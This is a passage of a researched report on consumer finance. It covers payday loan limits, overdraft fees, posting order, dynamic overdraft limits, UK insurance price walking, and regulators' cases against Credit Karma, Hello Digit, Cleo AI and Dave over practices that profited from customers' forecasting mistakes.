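Allcott and colleagues used the same simulations to compare regulations. The table shows borrowers' benefit from payday loans as a percentage of the benefit that people with no present focus would get under a $500 cap on loan size. Each range covers two assumptions about how strongly demand responds to price.

| Regulation | With the study's estimates | With the experts' guesses |
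|---|---|---|
| $500 cap on loan size | 89–96% | 47–81% |
| $500 cap and a limit on repeat loans | 93–97% | 88–96% |
| $400 cap on loan size | 80–89% | 47–76% |
| Ban that pushes people to loans with a 25% fee | 75–90% | 26–72% |

Bans make borrowers worse off in both columns, and a ban that removed all high-cost credit would reduce the benefit to zero. The limit on repeat loans, which requires repayment by the third due date, helps borrowers a little if they are as accurate as the survey suggests and a great deal if they are as naive as the experts thought. It reduces the benefit to people with no present focus by less than 1%, because they usually repay quickly anyway. A limit is therefore attractive even to someone who doubts the survey. However, the column for the experts' guesses probably exaggerates the harm from unlimited renewals, because its simulated borrowers renew more often than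 real ones do.

The model has other weaknesses. It takes the number of times people need to borrow as given, so it would miss borrowers who respond to a limit by splitting one long sequence of loans into several short ones. It also assumes that people know about any cheaper credit they could get. And because it describes a market that already has caps and disclosure rules, it does not support removing them.

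### The case for access to credit

Lenders and their defenders argue that people borrow at these prices because they badly need the money. Thaya Brook Knight wrote for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that federal limits would reduce borrowers' access to credit "at the exact moments they need it most". Some borrowers told the CFPB before its 2013 study that they valued how quickly they could get the loans and used them to avoid overdrawing an account or paying a bill late.

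*Banning Payday Loans Harms Borrowers*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, drew on the Indiana study to argue that payday lenders serve a need and that losing a source of credit does not help people who have trouble planning. Instead of a general limit on repeat loans, it proposed letting borrowers ban themselves from borrowing, as some gamblers ban themselves from casinos.

The argument is strong against a ban, at least for experienced borrowers. Studies of people who gained or lost access to payday loans, including one of UK applicants near lenders' approval cutoffs, have found both good and bad effects, so they don't settle whether a ban would help borrowers. The argument is weaker against a limit on renewals, which leaves the first loan available for an emergency. Self-exclusion would also miss many of those who make the largest forecasting errors, because a new borrower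 who expects to repay on time sees no reason to sign up. In the Indiana survey, borrowers with more recent loans were willing to pay more for the incentive to stay out of debt.

### What happened to the federal rule

The CFPB's 2017 payday rule included a limit of this kind. After three loans in a row, a borrower would have had to wait 30 days for another, long enough to cover nearly everyone's full pay cycle. J-PAL's *Understanding Borrowers' Decisions* notes that the rule also required lenders to check that customers could afford to repay. The bureau rescinded these requirements under a later director, Kathy Kraninger, arguing that they would reduce access to credit.

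The remaining provisions concern collection. After two consecutive failed attempts to withdraw payment from a borrower's bank account, the lender must get new permission before trying again, and it must also send certain notices. These provisions can save a borrower from repeated bank fees, but they do nothing about renewals she did not foresee. A lenders' trade group challenged them and lost on appeal in 2022, and the Supreme Court rejected the group's remaining challenge, to the CFPB's funding, in 2024, according to RegReport's *CFPB ‘will not prioritize’ enforcement, supervision of payday rule penalty limits* (2025).

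The provisions were due to take effect on 30 March 2025. Two days earlier, the CFPB announced that it would not prioritise enforcing them. In its July 2026 regulatory agenda, the CFPB planned a proposal to reconsider what was left of the rule, and classed the proposal as deregulation. *CFPB’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda Tees Up Long-Awaited NPRM to Reconsider Payday Lending* (National Law Review, 2026) advised lenders to keep complying in the meantime, because any change would take time to finalise and consumer advocates might challenge it in court.

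That leaves limits on repeat borrowing to the states, where short waiting periods have had little effect. Indiana's seven-day wait after five loans is shorter than most pay cycles, so a borrower can often wait it out before her money runs out. State attorneys general and banking regulators were still active against small-dollar lenders in 2025, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Payday and Small-Dollar Lending* (2026), and the firm expected them to continue.

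## What do regulators' data show about overdraft fees?

Overdraft customers follow much the same pattern as the payday borrowers in Indiana. Many who pay a fee did not expect it, but those who pay the most fees usually did. An important difference from payday loans is that the bank's software helps determine how many fees a customer pays, and it can turn a single mistake into several fees.

### Who is surprised by an overdraft

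The best figures on what customers expect come from the CFPB's *Overdraft and Nonsufficient Fund Fees* (2023). In January 2023 the CFPB mailed a survey to about 16,000 adults with credit records, and 3,212 completed it. The response rate was about half among people who had answered the previous year's survey and 15% among those receiving it for the first time, so the CFPB weighted the answers to adjust for the difference. The sample leaves out the roughly one in ten US adults who have no credit record. These adults tend to be younger and to live in poorer areas, so overdraft fees may be somewhat more common than the survey suggests.

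In a CFPB survey, 23.6% of respondents lived in a household that had paid an overdraft fee in the past 12 months. The CFPB asked these respondents about the most recent overdraft, and 43% said it surprised them, 35% had thought it was possible when they made the payment, and 22% had expected it. The answers depended heavily on how often the household paid overdraft fees.

| Overdraft fees in the past year | Share of fee-paying respondents | Surprised by the latest overdraft | Expected it |
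|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 63% | 51% | 15% |
| 4 to 10 | 23% | about 38% | 21% |
| More than 10 | 14% | 16% | 56% |

The 38% is calculated from the other figures. Answers about NSF fees showed the same pattern. Among households with one to three of these fees, 47% were surprised, compared with 21% of those with more.

### The customers who pay most of the fees

A small group of customers pays most overdraft fees. The CFPB's *Data Point* (2017) examined accounts at several large banks, which the agency said at the time held well over 40 million consumer accounts in total. Accounts with more than ten overdrafts and returned payments in a year made up 9% of accounts and paid 79% of the fees. Those with more than 20 made up about 5% of accounts and paid over 63% of the fees.

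The American Bankers Association (2017), a trade group, objected that a few large banks might not represent the whole industry. But according to the CFPB's *Study of Overdraft Programs* (2013), an earlier study of 39 banks by another regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, found that 9% of customers paid 84% of the fees, an even higher concentration.

The households that pay the most overdraft fees are therefore the least likely to be surprised by them, so it is hard to say how much of banks' fee income comes from mistakes. A rough estimate assumes that the latest overdraft is typical and that households with more than ten fees pay 79% of the total. Surprised customers would then account for 16% of that 79% and about 47% of the remaining 21%, or a little under a quarter of all fees, although they make up 43% of the people who paid a fee. Including customers who thought an overdraft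 was possible but did not expect one raises the estimate to about half.

This estimate of the share of fees that are unexpected is approximate, because it combines a 2023 household survey with account data from 2011 and 2012. If fees are less concentrated now, a larger share of them is unexpected. The CFPB's *Overdraft and NSF Practices at Very Large Financial Institutions* (2024), which covers eight institutions in 2022, found that 16.9% of accounts paid at least one overdraft fee and 3.1% paid at least twelve.

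The survey may also understate the mistakes of frequent payers. The National Consumer Law Center describes a customer who miscalculated her balance in June 2023 and withdrew $100 too much. Over the next three days she incurred $736 in overdraft fees and $288 in NSF fees. She almost certainly expected the last of those fees, but they all resulted from one miscalculation. A customer may also expect this week's overdraft but not have expected, when she opened the account, to pay for eleven in a year, which would cost $385 at $35 each. The survey may also overstate mistakes, because some respondents may have been surprised by an overdraft that another member of the household had expected.

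The CFPB explains the pattern by suggesting that some frequent payers may deliberately use overdrafts as a form of credit. If so, they are knowingly using a costly service, though not necessarily happily. The CFPB classed households as "frequent" payers if they paid both kinds of fee or at least four of one kind, and 81% of these households had struggled to pay a bill in the past year.

Many customers who overdrew may have had a cheaper way to borrow. Even among people in households with more than ten overdraft fees, about half had some credit available on a card. A typical overdraft of $50, repaid after three days with a $34 fee, has an APR of 8,273%, while borrowing $50 on a card with a 30% APR costs $1.25 for a month. Some of these customers may have needed to make payments that a card could not cover, and the CFPB could not see how much credit they had on the day they overdrew. But a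 customer can foresee an overdraft and still choose an expensive way to borrow, which the correct-forecast test would not count as a forecasting error.

As with payday loans, a model that selects customers for fee income would often pick people who expect to pay overdraft fees. People who pay these fees only occasionally more often fail to expect them, but each of them brings in much less money.

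### Posting the largest payment first

The order in which a bank's software posts payments, or deducts them from the account, can multiply the fees from a single shortfall. Most banks post the day's payments together overnight. Suppose a customer has $200 in her account and makes payments of $15, $20, $40 and $190, leaving her $65 short. The bank covers all four and charges $35 for each one that leaves the balance below zero.

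| Largest first | Balance | Fee | Smallest first | Balance | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $190 | $10 | none | $15 | $185 | none |
| $40 | −$30 | $35 | $20 | $165 | none |
| $20 | −$50 | $35 | $40 | $125 | none |
| $15 | −$65 | $35 | $190 | −$65 | $35 |
| Total fees | | $105 | | | $35 |

The balances leave out the fees, which the bank deducts afterwards. Posting the largest payment first triples the customer's cost, although she borrows $65 either way.

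Banks have argued that customers want their largest payments, such as rent, to go through first. That can matter if the bank will not cover the whole shortfall. If the bank let this customer overdraw by only $50, posting the smallest payments first would leave the $190 payment unpaid, while posting the largest first would leave only the $15 payment unpaid. When the bank covers everything, as in the table, the order affects only the fees.

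The CFPB found in 2013 that no two banks in its study posted payments in the same order. Some sorted all payments by size, some by type first, and some by time of purchase. More than 40% of the large banks examined in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Consumers Need Protection From Excessive Overdraft Costs* (2016) still posted the largest payments first.

Wells Fargo customers in California challenged the practice in *Gutierrez v. Wells Fargo Bank*. In 2010 a federal trial judge found that the bank had adopted largest-first posting for debit card purchases to collect more fees, and had misled customers about it. The judge ordered the bank to repay about $203 million. An appeals court ruled in 2012 that federal banking law allowed the bank to choose its posting order, even if that order was unfair under California law. But it also ruled that California could penalise misleading statements about the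 order, and the trial judge reinstated the award on that basis in 2013. Several other banks settled similar lawsuits.

Wells Fargo's posting order was a trap designed by people at the bank, who applied it to customers without predicting who would make a mistake. It still did the most damage to customers who misjudged their balances, because those who never ran short paid no overdraft fees under either order.

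A customer can incur an overdraft fee even if she checks her balance before making a purchase. A card purchase may go through while she has enough money, then post a day or two later, after another payment has emptied the account. In 2024 the CFPB ordered Navy Federal Credit Union to pay $95 million over such fees, but the agency ended the order in 2025 under new leadership, according to the National Consumer Law Center.

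### Limits that software resets

Bank managers once decided cheque by cheque whether to cover an overdraft. Debit card purchases need an answer within seconds, so banks automated the decision and gave each account an overdraft limit, the most the customer can overdraw. Some banks use a fixed limit, such as $500 for everyone with the same kind of account. Others use a dynamic limit, which software resets based on each account's recent activity.

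Banks commonly calculate a dynamic overdraft limit from the age of the account, its average balance, its pattern of deposits, its past overdrafts and the customer's other business with the bank. The CFPB reported in 2013 that many banks combined these inputs in formulas designed to manage credit risk, overdraft revenue and customer retention. None of the banks in its study that used dynamic limits told customers what their limits were. Most of the study banks reported average limits between $500 and $1,000, and about 8% of accounts had no overdraft cover.

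The eight institutions in the CFPB's 2024 study listed similar inputs. Three mentioned automated systems that adjusted limits on a regular schedule, and one said it did not disclose the limit to customers. *Data-Driven Overdraft Program Boosts Purchasing Power for Consumers, Businesses* (Barrett, 2019), an article sponsored by the software vendor Velocity Solutions, describes a system that recalculates each customer's limit every day.

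A higher overdraft limit can increase fees even if the customer's spending stays the same. Suppose a customer has $10 left before payday, has agreed to overdraft coverage on her debit card, and tries to make three $20 purchases.

| Overdraft limit | Purchases the bank approves | Fees at $35 each |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | none | $0 |
| $30 | two | $70 |
| $200 | three | $105 |

Banks generally charge nothing for declining a card purchase, so the customer with no overdraft cover goes without $60 of goods but pays no fees. The customer with a $200 limit gets all the goods but pays $105 in fees. The higher limit helps her if she knows she is about to overdraw and needs the goods badly enough, but it makes her mistake more expensive if she wrongly thinks she has $100 in the account.

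The CFPB's *Data Point* (2014) found that most overdraft fees on debit cards came from purchases of $24 or less and that most customers repaid within three days, according to a summary by the law firm Manatt. The study also found that 18% of accounts with more than 30 debit card payments a month had more than ten overdrafts a year, compared with 0.6% of accounts that never used a debit card. People who pay often by card may differ in other ways, but each extra payment is also another chance to lose track of the balance.

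A bank has a strong financial reason to approve these payments. In the CFPB's 2024 study, the five institutions with usable data collected an average of $32.50 for each overdraft that carried a fee. They lost $5.34 per fee to customers who never repaid, and the CFPB allowed another $1 for funding and customer service, which leaves about $26. Software that sets limits to maximise profit will therefore favour customers who overdraw often and repay, whether or not they expect the fees.

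### What vendors promised banks

Companies that sell this software have advertised the extra revenue. On its product page *Deposit Overdraft Management*, FICO, the company best known for credit scores, offers banks decisions that "increase overdraft fee revenue by 10%". FICO does not explain how it measured the increase or what it was comparing. It also tells banks that 8% of account holders provide about 75% of fee revenue.

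FICO says its software can balance revenue against risk and customer satisfaction, within limits the bank sets. FICO also offers "champion/challenger" testing, a form of A/B test like the one that led the toy lender to choose the payday loan. If the bank scores strategies by fee revenue, it could choose one that earns more because customers lose track of their balances, even if nobody at the bank was looking for such a strategy.

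Velocity Solutions' *Why Community Banks Need to Offer Dynamic Overdraft Limits* (2019) makes a similar offer to smaller banks. It says that if their limits are static, their overdraft revenue probably is too. It calls declined card purchases a missed opportunity for income when the customer has opted in to overdraft cover, on the grounds that these customers have asked for the service and are willing to pay. Some of them may have opted in for emergencies and not know that today's purchase will cost them $35.

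These are sales claims, so they are better evidence of what vendors thought banks wanted than of what the software achieved. Vendors advertised fee revenue as a goal of the software, alongside lower losses and better service, but their claims do not show that any system learned to find customers who misjudge their balances. The software's inputs, including past overdrafts and irregular deposits, could help predict such mistakes, but the CFPB has not published a comparison of customers' overdraft limits with the fees those customers expected to pay.

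### The argument from ability to repay

Vendors defend dynamic limits mainly on the grounds that the limits match the amount a customer can overdraw to her ability to repay. In *Overdraft Isn't Over*, Velocity's chief executive, Leonard, gives the example of a customer with $650 of monthly deposits and a standard $750 overdraft limit. She could build up a debt larger than her monthly income, lose the account and then struggle to open another. A limit based on her deposits would protect her from that.

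This is a good argument against giving everyone the same limit. Leonard also urges banks to cap daily fees, waive fees on very small overdrafts, offer cheaper loans to heavy users, and consider restricting the service for customers whose fees take up too much of their deposits. A customer who deposits $1,000 a month and pays five $30 fees would be one candidate for restriction. These rules would limit the harm from customers' mistakes as well as the bank's own losses.

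But a customer who can repay an overdraft may not know what it will cost her. A system that measures repayment would give the same generous limit to a customer who overdraws deliberately and to one who keeps forgetting when her bills are due, as long as both repay within days. The bank could rely on the forgetful customer for fees she doesn't expect, because she can afford to pay them.

The industry's main evidence is a 2017 study by G. Michael Flores of the consulting firm Bretton Woods. The American Bankers Association commissioned it, according to Leonard, who discloses that Velocity sells the kind of software the study examined. Flores analysed a year of data from 4.6 million accounts at 11 banks with dynamic limits. Customers with less than $24,000 in annual deposits held 41.3% of the accounts but had 21.5% of the overdrafts. Among customers who used the overdraft service, those with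 the lowest deposits averaged 10 overdrafts a year, while those with more than $60,000 averaged 18. Lower-deposit customers were also more likely to receive refunds and waivers.

These results are evidence against the idea that dynamic limits concentrate overdrafts on the poorest customers. But they are partly a result of the limits themselves, since customers with small deposits tend to get low limits and so have less room to overdraw. In the CFPB's 2023 survey, lower-income people were more likely to live in a household that had paid an overdraft or NSF fee (34% of those with household incomes below $65,000, compared with about 10% of those above $175,000). Both findings could be true, because the CFPB counted households with at least one fee and Flores counted overdrafts by the size of deposits.

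According to Barrett, Flores also concluded that overdrafts give customers an economic benefit of more than seven to one. That figure is the money banks advanced divided by the fees they charged. But customers have to repay the advance, so it is not a gain. By the same method, the $100 payday loan with a $15 fee would have a benefit of almost seven to one. The ratio measures how much credit customers got for each dollar of fees, not whether they would have taken it if they had foreseen the cost.

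Leonard also points out that overdraft fees accounted for less than 0.15% of complaints to the CFPB in 2020. The share may be low because most customers accept the fees, or because customers who lose track of their balances blame themselves.

### The $5 rule and its repeal

In December 2024 the CFPB adopted a rule that would have removed most of the profit from overdraft fees at banks and credit unions with more than $10 billion in assets. An institution could charge $5 per overdraft, or more if it could show higher costs. To profit from overdrafts, it would have to offer them as ordinary credit, such as a credit line, and disclose the APR. The CFPB had first considered a fee as low as $3, based on average losses from unpaid overdrafts, but raised it to cover other costs. It expected the rule to save customers up to $5 billion a year, or about $225 for each household that paid overdraft fees.

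The cap would have changed what banks had reason to make their software look for. The CFPB's data on 18 types of account put banks' average cost at about $6 per overdraft that carried a fee, or about $3 per overdraft when the many they covered for free are included. With a $5 fee, a bank that kept its existing waivers would lose about $1 on each overdraft it charged for, while a bank that charged for every overdraft would earn about $2 on each. Either way, the bank would have far less reason to encourage overdrafts than it does with a margin of $26. These figures assume that customers would overdraw and repay as they did before.

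Banks and their suppliers warned that banks would cover fewer payments if fees were capped. The study of US fee caps by Dlugosz, Melzer and Morgan partly supports that warning. But Capital One continued to cover overdrafts after it stopped charging for them, and told the CFPB in 2024 that the change had been good for business because it attracted and kept customers. A large bank with many other sources of income can probably afford this more easily than a small one that depends on fees.

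Congress cancelled the rule in May 2025 under the Congressional Review Act, which lets it overturn recent regulations by a simple majority. The Act also prevents the CFPB from adopting a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a new law allowing it. Some states have pursued their own limits. A California law capped overdraft and NSF fees at state-chartered credit unions at $14 from January 2026. New York's banking regulator proposed rules in January 2025 that would stop state-chartered banks from processing electronic payments in ways intended to maximise fees, but it had not finalised them by June 2026.

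### What banks collect now

The National Consumer Law Center projected more than $12 billion in overdraft and NSF fees for 2025, starting from an estimate of $12.1 billion for 2024 by the Financial Health Network, a nonprofit research group. Overdraft revenue at the largest banks then rose by 2.3%, and the same increase across the industry would bring the total to about $12.4 billion. Small banks and credit unions may not have followed the same trend, and the federal credit union regulator stopped requiring large credit unions to report this income in 2025.

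Banks probably collected much more in the past, although estimates vary widely. One industry analyst put overdraft revenue at $37.1 billion in 2009 and $32 billion in 2012, according to the CFPB's 2013 study. Extrapolating from the CFPB's sample gave $12.6 billion for 2011, which the CFPB considered too low.

The amount a customer pays still depends heavily on the bank. JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo each collected about $1 billion in overdraft fees in 2025. Per account, Wells Fargo took in about $15, Regions Bank $30 and Woodforest Bank $94. Some of that gap must come from differences between their customers, but a bank's policies can also have a large effect. Bank of America lowered its fee to $10 and made several other changes, which together reduced its overdraft revenue by 97% over a decade.

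## Which real systems have been caught or accused?

Regulators have accused several companies of using automated systems in ways that profited from customers' mistakes. In most of these cases, people at the company wrote the misleading claim or set the fee, and the software played a smaller part. The closest case to learned exploitation comes from British insurance, where insurers used models to predict which customers would not switch and charged them more.

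### Insurers that charged loyal customers more

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, began a study of home and motor insurance in October 2018. Its final report, *General insurance pricing practices* (2020), found that most firms in the sample raised a customer's price each time she renewed, a practice the industry calls price walking. The FCA compared average prices for customers who posed the same typical risk.

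| Policy | New customer | With the insurer more than five years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | £285 | £370 | 30% |
| Buildings | £130 | £238 | 83% |
| Buildings and contents | £165 | £287 | 74% |
| Contents only | £56 | £138 | 146% |

People who had stayed with their insurer for at least five years held 10 million policies. The FCA calculated that 6 million policyholders paid high prices in 2018, and that they would have saved £1.2 billion, or about £200 each, if they had paid the average price for their risk.

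The interim version of the FCA's *General insurance pricing practices*, published in October 2019, describes how firms set these prices. Firms used one set of models to estimate what a customer was likely to claim and others to predict her behaviour. A conversion model estimated her chance of accepting a first quote, a retention model estimated her chance of renewing at each possible price, and a third kind predicted whether she would buy add-ons. Most firms in the sample also estimated each customer's lifetime value, including income from renewals and add-ons. Each firm chose its own objective, such as profit, retention or the number of customers.

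A hypothetical example shows how a retention model affects prices. An insurer spends £200 a year covering each of two customers and can offer to renew their policies at £220 or £280.

| Customer | Chance of renewing at £220 | Expected profit | Chance of renewing at £280 | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares prices every year | 80% | £16 | 10% | £8 |
| Assumes her renewal price is competitive | 95% | £19 | 90% | £72 |

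To maximise profit, the insurer charges the first customer £220 and the second £280. The second customer might like the company's service, or might rather pay £60 more than spend an evening on comparison websites, but the model would still charge her £280.

Firms had plenty of data for such predictions. Their pricing models used from under 50 to over 400 factors. The factors used to set final prices or profit margins included a customer's web browser, the time of day she bought the policy, where she shopped, her credit search history and whether her policy renewed automatically. Firms also kept their models up to date by repeatedly testing small price changes to see how many customers accepted them.

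The FCA surveyed more than 10,000 customers of 18 insurers and matched some of their answers to their price records, which gave it better evidence about customers' mistakes than most lending studies have. People who paid high premiums were less likely to understand how renewing affected their price. Some thought that an increase reflected rising costs across the industry. Since 2017, insurers had had to show last year's price on the renewal quote, so these customers could see the increase, but they misjudged what a rival would have charged. A new customer who expected later prices to follow the cost of covering her would also have predicted wrongly.

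The FCA concluded that firms earned higher margins from less aware customers and competed to attract them. It did not find that overall profits were excessive. Insurers often gave new customers a discount, sometimes pricing below cost, and spent an estimated £2 billion a year on attracting business. This resembles Gabaix and Laibson's bank, which spends its fee income on gifts for new customers.

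Insurers mainly defended the increases as a way to recover losses on introductory discounts. Suppose a firm loses £30 on a new customer and earns £40 each time she renews. If she renews four times, the firm makes £130, so it can afford the discount even if only about one new customer in five stays that long and the rest leave after a year. But recovering the discount explains only the first increase in this example, and the FCA found that many firms kept raising their margins after recovering the discount. Most firms capped those margins in some way, and most had added protections for potentially vulnerable customers, such as not optimising prices for people over a certain age.

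Managers at insurers chose to raise prices at renewal and used models to predict who would accept the increase. None of the main types of model the FCA describes predicted whether a customer understood the market, but a model could still find customers who didn't through any factor that correlated with staying. A few firms reviewed their pricing factors and changed or dropped some that had unintentionally correlated with potential vulnerability, which suggests their models had picked up patterns that staff did not intend. Other price walking needed no prediction. Insurers knew little about customers on discontinued policies, so some insurers may have raised those customers' prices by the same amount every year.

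The FCA reached its conclusions by studying the whole market, not by bringing a case against one firm. It responded with a new pricing rule, so it did not have to prove what any model had learned.

### What the insurance ban changed

Since 1 January 2022, UK rules have barred home and motor insurers from charging a renewing customer more than they would charge her as a new customer through the same sales channel. The insurer in the example could still predict that its second customer would accept £280. But to charge her that, it would have to quote £280 to new customers like her, many of whom would buy elsewhere.

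FCA economists Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) found in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* that existing home insurance customers paid an average of £95.38 more than new ones before the ban and £49.17 more afterwards. The remaining gap does not necessarily mean that firms broke the rule, since the two groups may differ in other ways. When supervisors investigated firms with suspicious patterns, they generally found technical pricing errors or an acceptable explanation.

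New motor insurance customers paid £20.76 more than existing ones before the ban on price walking and £109.19 more after it. The FCA counts this as a success because new customers are riskier on average, and overcharging loyal customers had hidden this difference in risk. Average prices rose by £111.14 for new customers and £22.71 for existing ones, at a time of high inflation.

Chan and colleagues estimated what prices would have been without the ban, to separate its effect from inflation. They put the saving at £6.63 per motor policy, or about £1.6 billion over ten years, although the saving could be as low as £163 million or as high as £3.0 billion. The FCA had predicted savings of £2.5 billion on motor insurance and £1.7 billion on home insurance, but the evaluation found no statistically significant effect on home insurance prices.

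Long-standing motor customers had been paying £85 more than new ones, so a saving of £6.63 is small. This is probably because much of the extra £85 had been funding discounts for new customers, so the ban moved money between customers more than it lowered the average price. People who used to switch every year may well have lost out, as sophisticated bank customers do when a fee cap reduces the subsidy they get from customers who pay the fees.

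Insurers could also have made up for lost income by offering less cover. Chan and colleagues found mixed evidence on quality. Cover limits rose and the number of features in standard policies did not fall, but the compulsory excess on motor policies, the part of a claim that the customer must pay, also rose. Fairer Finance, a UK consumer group, thought it strange that the FCA distanced itself from the idea that the ban had led to thinner policies, because the evaluation itself cites research showing that the number of basic "essentials" policies had tripled.

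### Credit Karma's test of "pre-approved"

Credit Karma gives people free credit scores and recommends other companies' cards and loans. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, accused it of telling members they were "pre-approved" for cards when the card companies had not approved them. According to its complaint, *In the Matter of Credit Karma, LLC* (2022), this went on from at least February 2018 to April 2021. For many of the offers, card companies turned down almost a third of applicants. Applying also triggered a credit check, which often lowered the scores of people who were then refused.

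Credit Karma had run an A/B test comparing "pre-approved" with a message telling members they had "Excellent" odds of approval, and "pre-approved" got more clicks. The size of the increase is blacked out in the published complaint. The FTC alleged that staff knew the claim was profitable and knew that members clicked more because it made them feel certain.

Credit Karma rejected the allegations in a statement, *FTC Agreement Allows Company to Maintain Focus on Helping Members* (2022). It said it had used the term for only a small subset of offers and had stopped before the settlement. It also argued that its interests matched its members', because it earned nothing when a lender turned someone down.

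That fairly answers any suggestion that the company wanted people to be refused. But a company paid on approval can still earn more by making a false promise. Suppose 500 members apply when they see "Excellent" odds and 650 apply when they see "pre-approved", and lenders approve 70% of applicants either way.

| Message | Applications | Approvals that earn a commission | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
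| "Excellent" odds | 500 | 350 | 150 |
| "Pre-approved" | 650 | 455 | 195 |

The false claim brings in 105 extra commissions and leads another 45 people to waste an application. Under the correct-forecast test, those 105 commissions depend on a mistake, because the members who got the cards would not have applied if they had known their real odds. Many of them may still be happy with their card, so the company's gain is a poor measure of the harm.

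Credit Karma also said that its members' approval rate was over 50% higher than the national average of 36%, which suggests its recommendations helped people find cards they could get. However, the figure comes from the last three months of 2021, after the company had dropped the "pre-approved" wording. A high average approval rate also does not mean that approval was certain, as the company had promised.

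No court ruled on the allegations. Credit Karma settled without admitting or denying them, according to the final documents in the FTC's *In the Matter of Credit Karma, LLC*. The company paid $3 million and must keep records of its A/B tests and other research into how customers respond to its claims about approval. The FTC notified 497,425 people that they might be eligible for money and later sent more than $2.5 million to the 50,994 who filed valid claims, about $50 each.

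The FTC received only about 30 complaints about the "pre-approved" offers in the five years before it announced the case, and nearly 900 in the five months after. A firm that relies on complaints to detect when its software is misleading customers could therefore miss a problem affecting hundreds of thousands of people.

An A/B test also led the toy lender to the payday loan that earned more from naive borrowers, but Credit Karma's staff wrote both messages and, according to the FTC, understood why one did better. The company's training materials told customer service staff to expect questions from people whose "pre-approved" applications had been denied. One support employee agreed with a frustrated customer that if she had only a good chance of approval, "then we should call it that."

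The Credit Karma case involves a designed trap and a test that showed how well it worked. Credit Karma held more than 2,500 pieces of data on each member, which might have been enough to predict who would take "pre-approved" literally, but the complaint does not allege that it used the data that way.

### Hello Digit's faulty savings algorithm

Hello Digit sold an app for people who found it hard to save. For $5 a month, its algorithm analyzed a customer's bank account, calculated how much she could spare, and moved that amount into savings. The company promised that it would never transfer more than she could afford and that it would refund any overdraft fee it caused. The CFPB's *Hello Digit, LLC* (2022) found that the transfers routinely caused overdrafts and that the company did not always pay the refunds.

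Digit had received nearly 70,000 refund requests since 2017, according to the CFPB. NAFCU's *Algorithmic Action* (2022), a post by a credit union trade group that quotes the CFPB's order, reports that under its internal rules, Digit refunded no more than two overdrafts per customer. Digit also refused refunds to customers who had cancelled or disconnected their bank account, even if they had left because of the overdraft.

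The overdraft fees went to the customers' banks, so Digit did not profit from them directly. The algorithm was meant to avoid overdrafts, and they cost Digit money whenever it paid a refund. The CFPB alleged that Digit knew its algorithm sometimes used outdated or inaccurate information, according to a summary on the legal website JD Supra. Digit appears to have tolerated a faulty product. Its refund rules left customers with part of the cost of each error, which gave Digit less reason to fix the algorithm.

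Digit did profit from a different misunderstanding. After it began charging a subscription, it told customers that it would no longer keep the interest on their savings, but it still kept a significant amount. Customers who believed this claim would have overestimated how much their savings would earn. People made the decision to keep the interest, and it was unrelated to how the algorithm chose its transfers.

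Oportun, a lender that bought Digit in 2021, disagreed with the CFPB but said it was happy to settle. It told Banking Dive that fewer than 0.008% of transfers caused an overdraft fee, while the CFPB alleged that 1% to 2% of users had overdrawn because of the service. Both figures could be right. If a customer has 200 transfers and each has a 0.008% chance of causing an overdraft, her chance of at least one is about 1.6%. An automated system that acts on the same person hundreds of times can therefore harm a noticeable share of its customers even if its error rate per decision is tiny.

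Digit did not admit the allegations but agreed to pay a $2.7 million penalty and at least $68,145 to customers it had refused to refund. Oportun said the refund money was for 1,947 people, about $35 each.

### Apps that lend before payday

Of the products in these cases, cash advance apps are the closest to a payday loan. More than 10 million Americans had used some form of early wage access as of 2024, according to CFPB figures cited in the Fortune article *10 million Americans are using payday advance loan apps* (Rogelberg, 2026). That total includes services offered through employers and apps that deal directly with workers. Transaction volume grew by 90% between 2021 and 2022, according to the same article.

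Rogelberg also describes an October 2026 report from the Center for Responsible Lending, a group that campaigns against high-cost credit. Its researchers analysed the bank transactions of 10,000 people and found that 96% of the advances from direct-to-consumer apps came with a fee or tip. These charges averaged nearly $208 a year, and the APR on an average advance was 232%.

A customer who pays $8 every two weeks would pay $208 in a year. Each charge looks small, but each repayment comes out of her next pay, which may leave her short again. If she expected to use the app only once, $200 of that was a surprise, but bank transactions can't show what she expected.

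#### Cleo AI

Cleo AI offers a budgeting app with a chatbot and gives cash advances to paying subscribers. The FTC sued it in March 2025, alleging that its advertisements promised much larger advances than almost anyone received. The FTC also alleged that customers found out how much they could borrow only after subscribing, and that they could not cancel while they still owed money. Cleo settled for $17 million. In October 2026, the FTC announced that it was sending more than $15.8 million to affected customers.

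The alleged practices relied on two forecasting errors. Customers overestimated the advance they would get and expected to be able to cancel whenever they liked. Suppose a customer who needs $250 subscribes for $6 a month, and the app offers her $40. She wouldn't have subscribed if she had known this, so under the correct-forecast test the company loses her subscription fees. If she takes the $40, she has to keep paying the monthly fee until she can repay the advance.

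The company settled, so no court ruled on whether the allegations were true. The allegations also had little to do with AI, despite the company's name. They concerned its marketing and cancellation process, both of which people design, not a model that had learned to pick out customers who would overestimate their advance.

#### Dave

Dave, another cash advance app, relies more on software to make lending decisions. Its underwriting model, CashAI, sets the size of each advance based on the customer's bank transactions. Dave now charges $5 or 5% of the advance, whichever is higher, according to *Payday Loan App Dave Files National Bank Application* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the application.

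With that minimum fee, the model's decision also affects the price.

| Advance | Fee | Fee as a share of the advance | APR if repaid in seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | $5 | 20% | 1,043% |
| $50 | $5 | 10% | 521% |
| $100 | $5 | 5% | 261% |

A cautious model that offers a customer $50 instead of $100 reduces the company's losses if she defaults, but doubles what she pays per dollar borrowed. She might also come back sooner because $50 did not cover her bill. If Dave tuned the model to raise fee income per customer, it might learn to offer amounts that bring people back. That is only a possibility, and none of the allegations Rouzer describes concerns what the model was trained to do.

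The FTC sued Dave in November 2024 over what the company told its customers, and the Justice Department has since taken over the case. The FTC alleged that Dave misled people about how much they could borrow, what it would cost, and what happened to the "tips" it collected, which Dave said would pay for healthy meals. The FTC also alleged that many users did not realise they were paying a tip or that they could avoid it. Such a tip would be an unexpected fee. A court has found these allegations plausible, which lets the case continue but does not establish that they are true.

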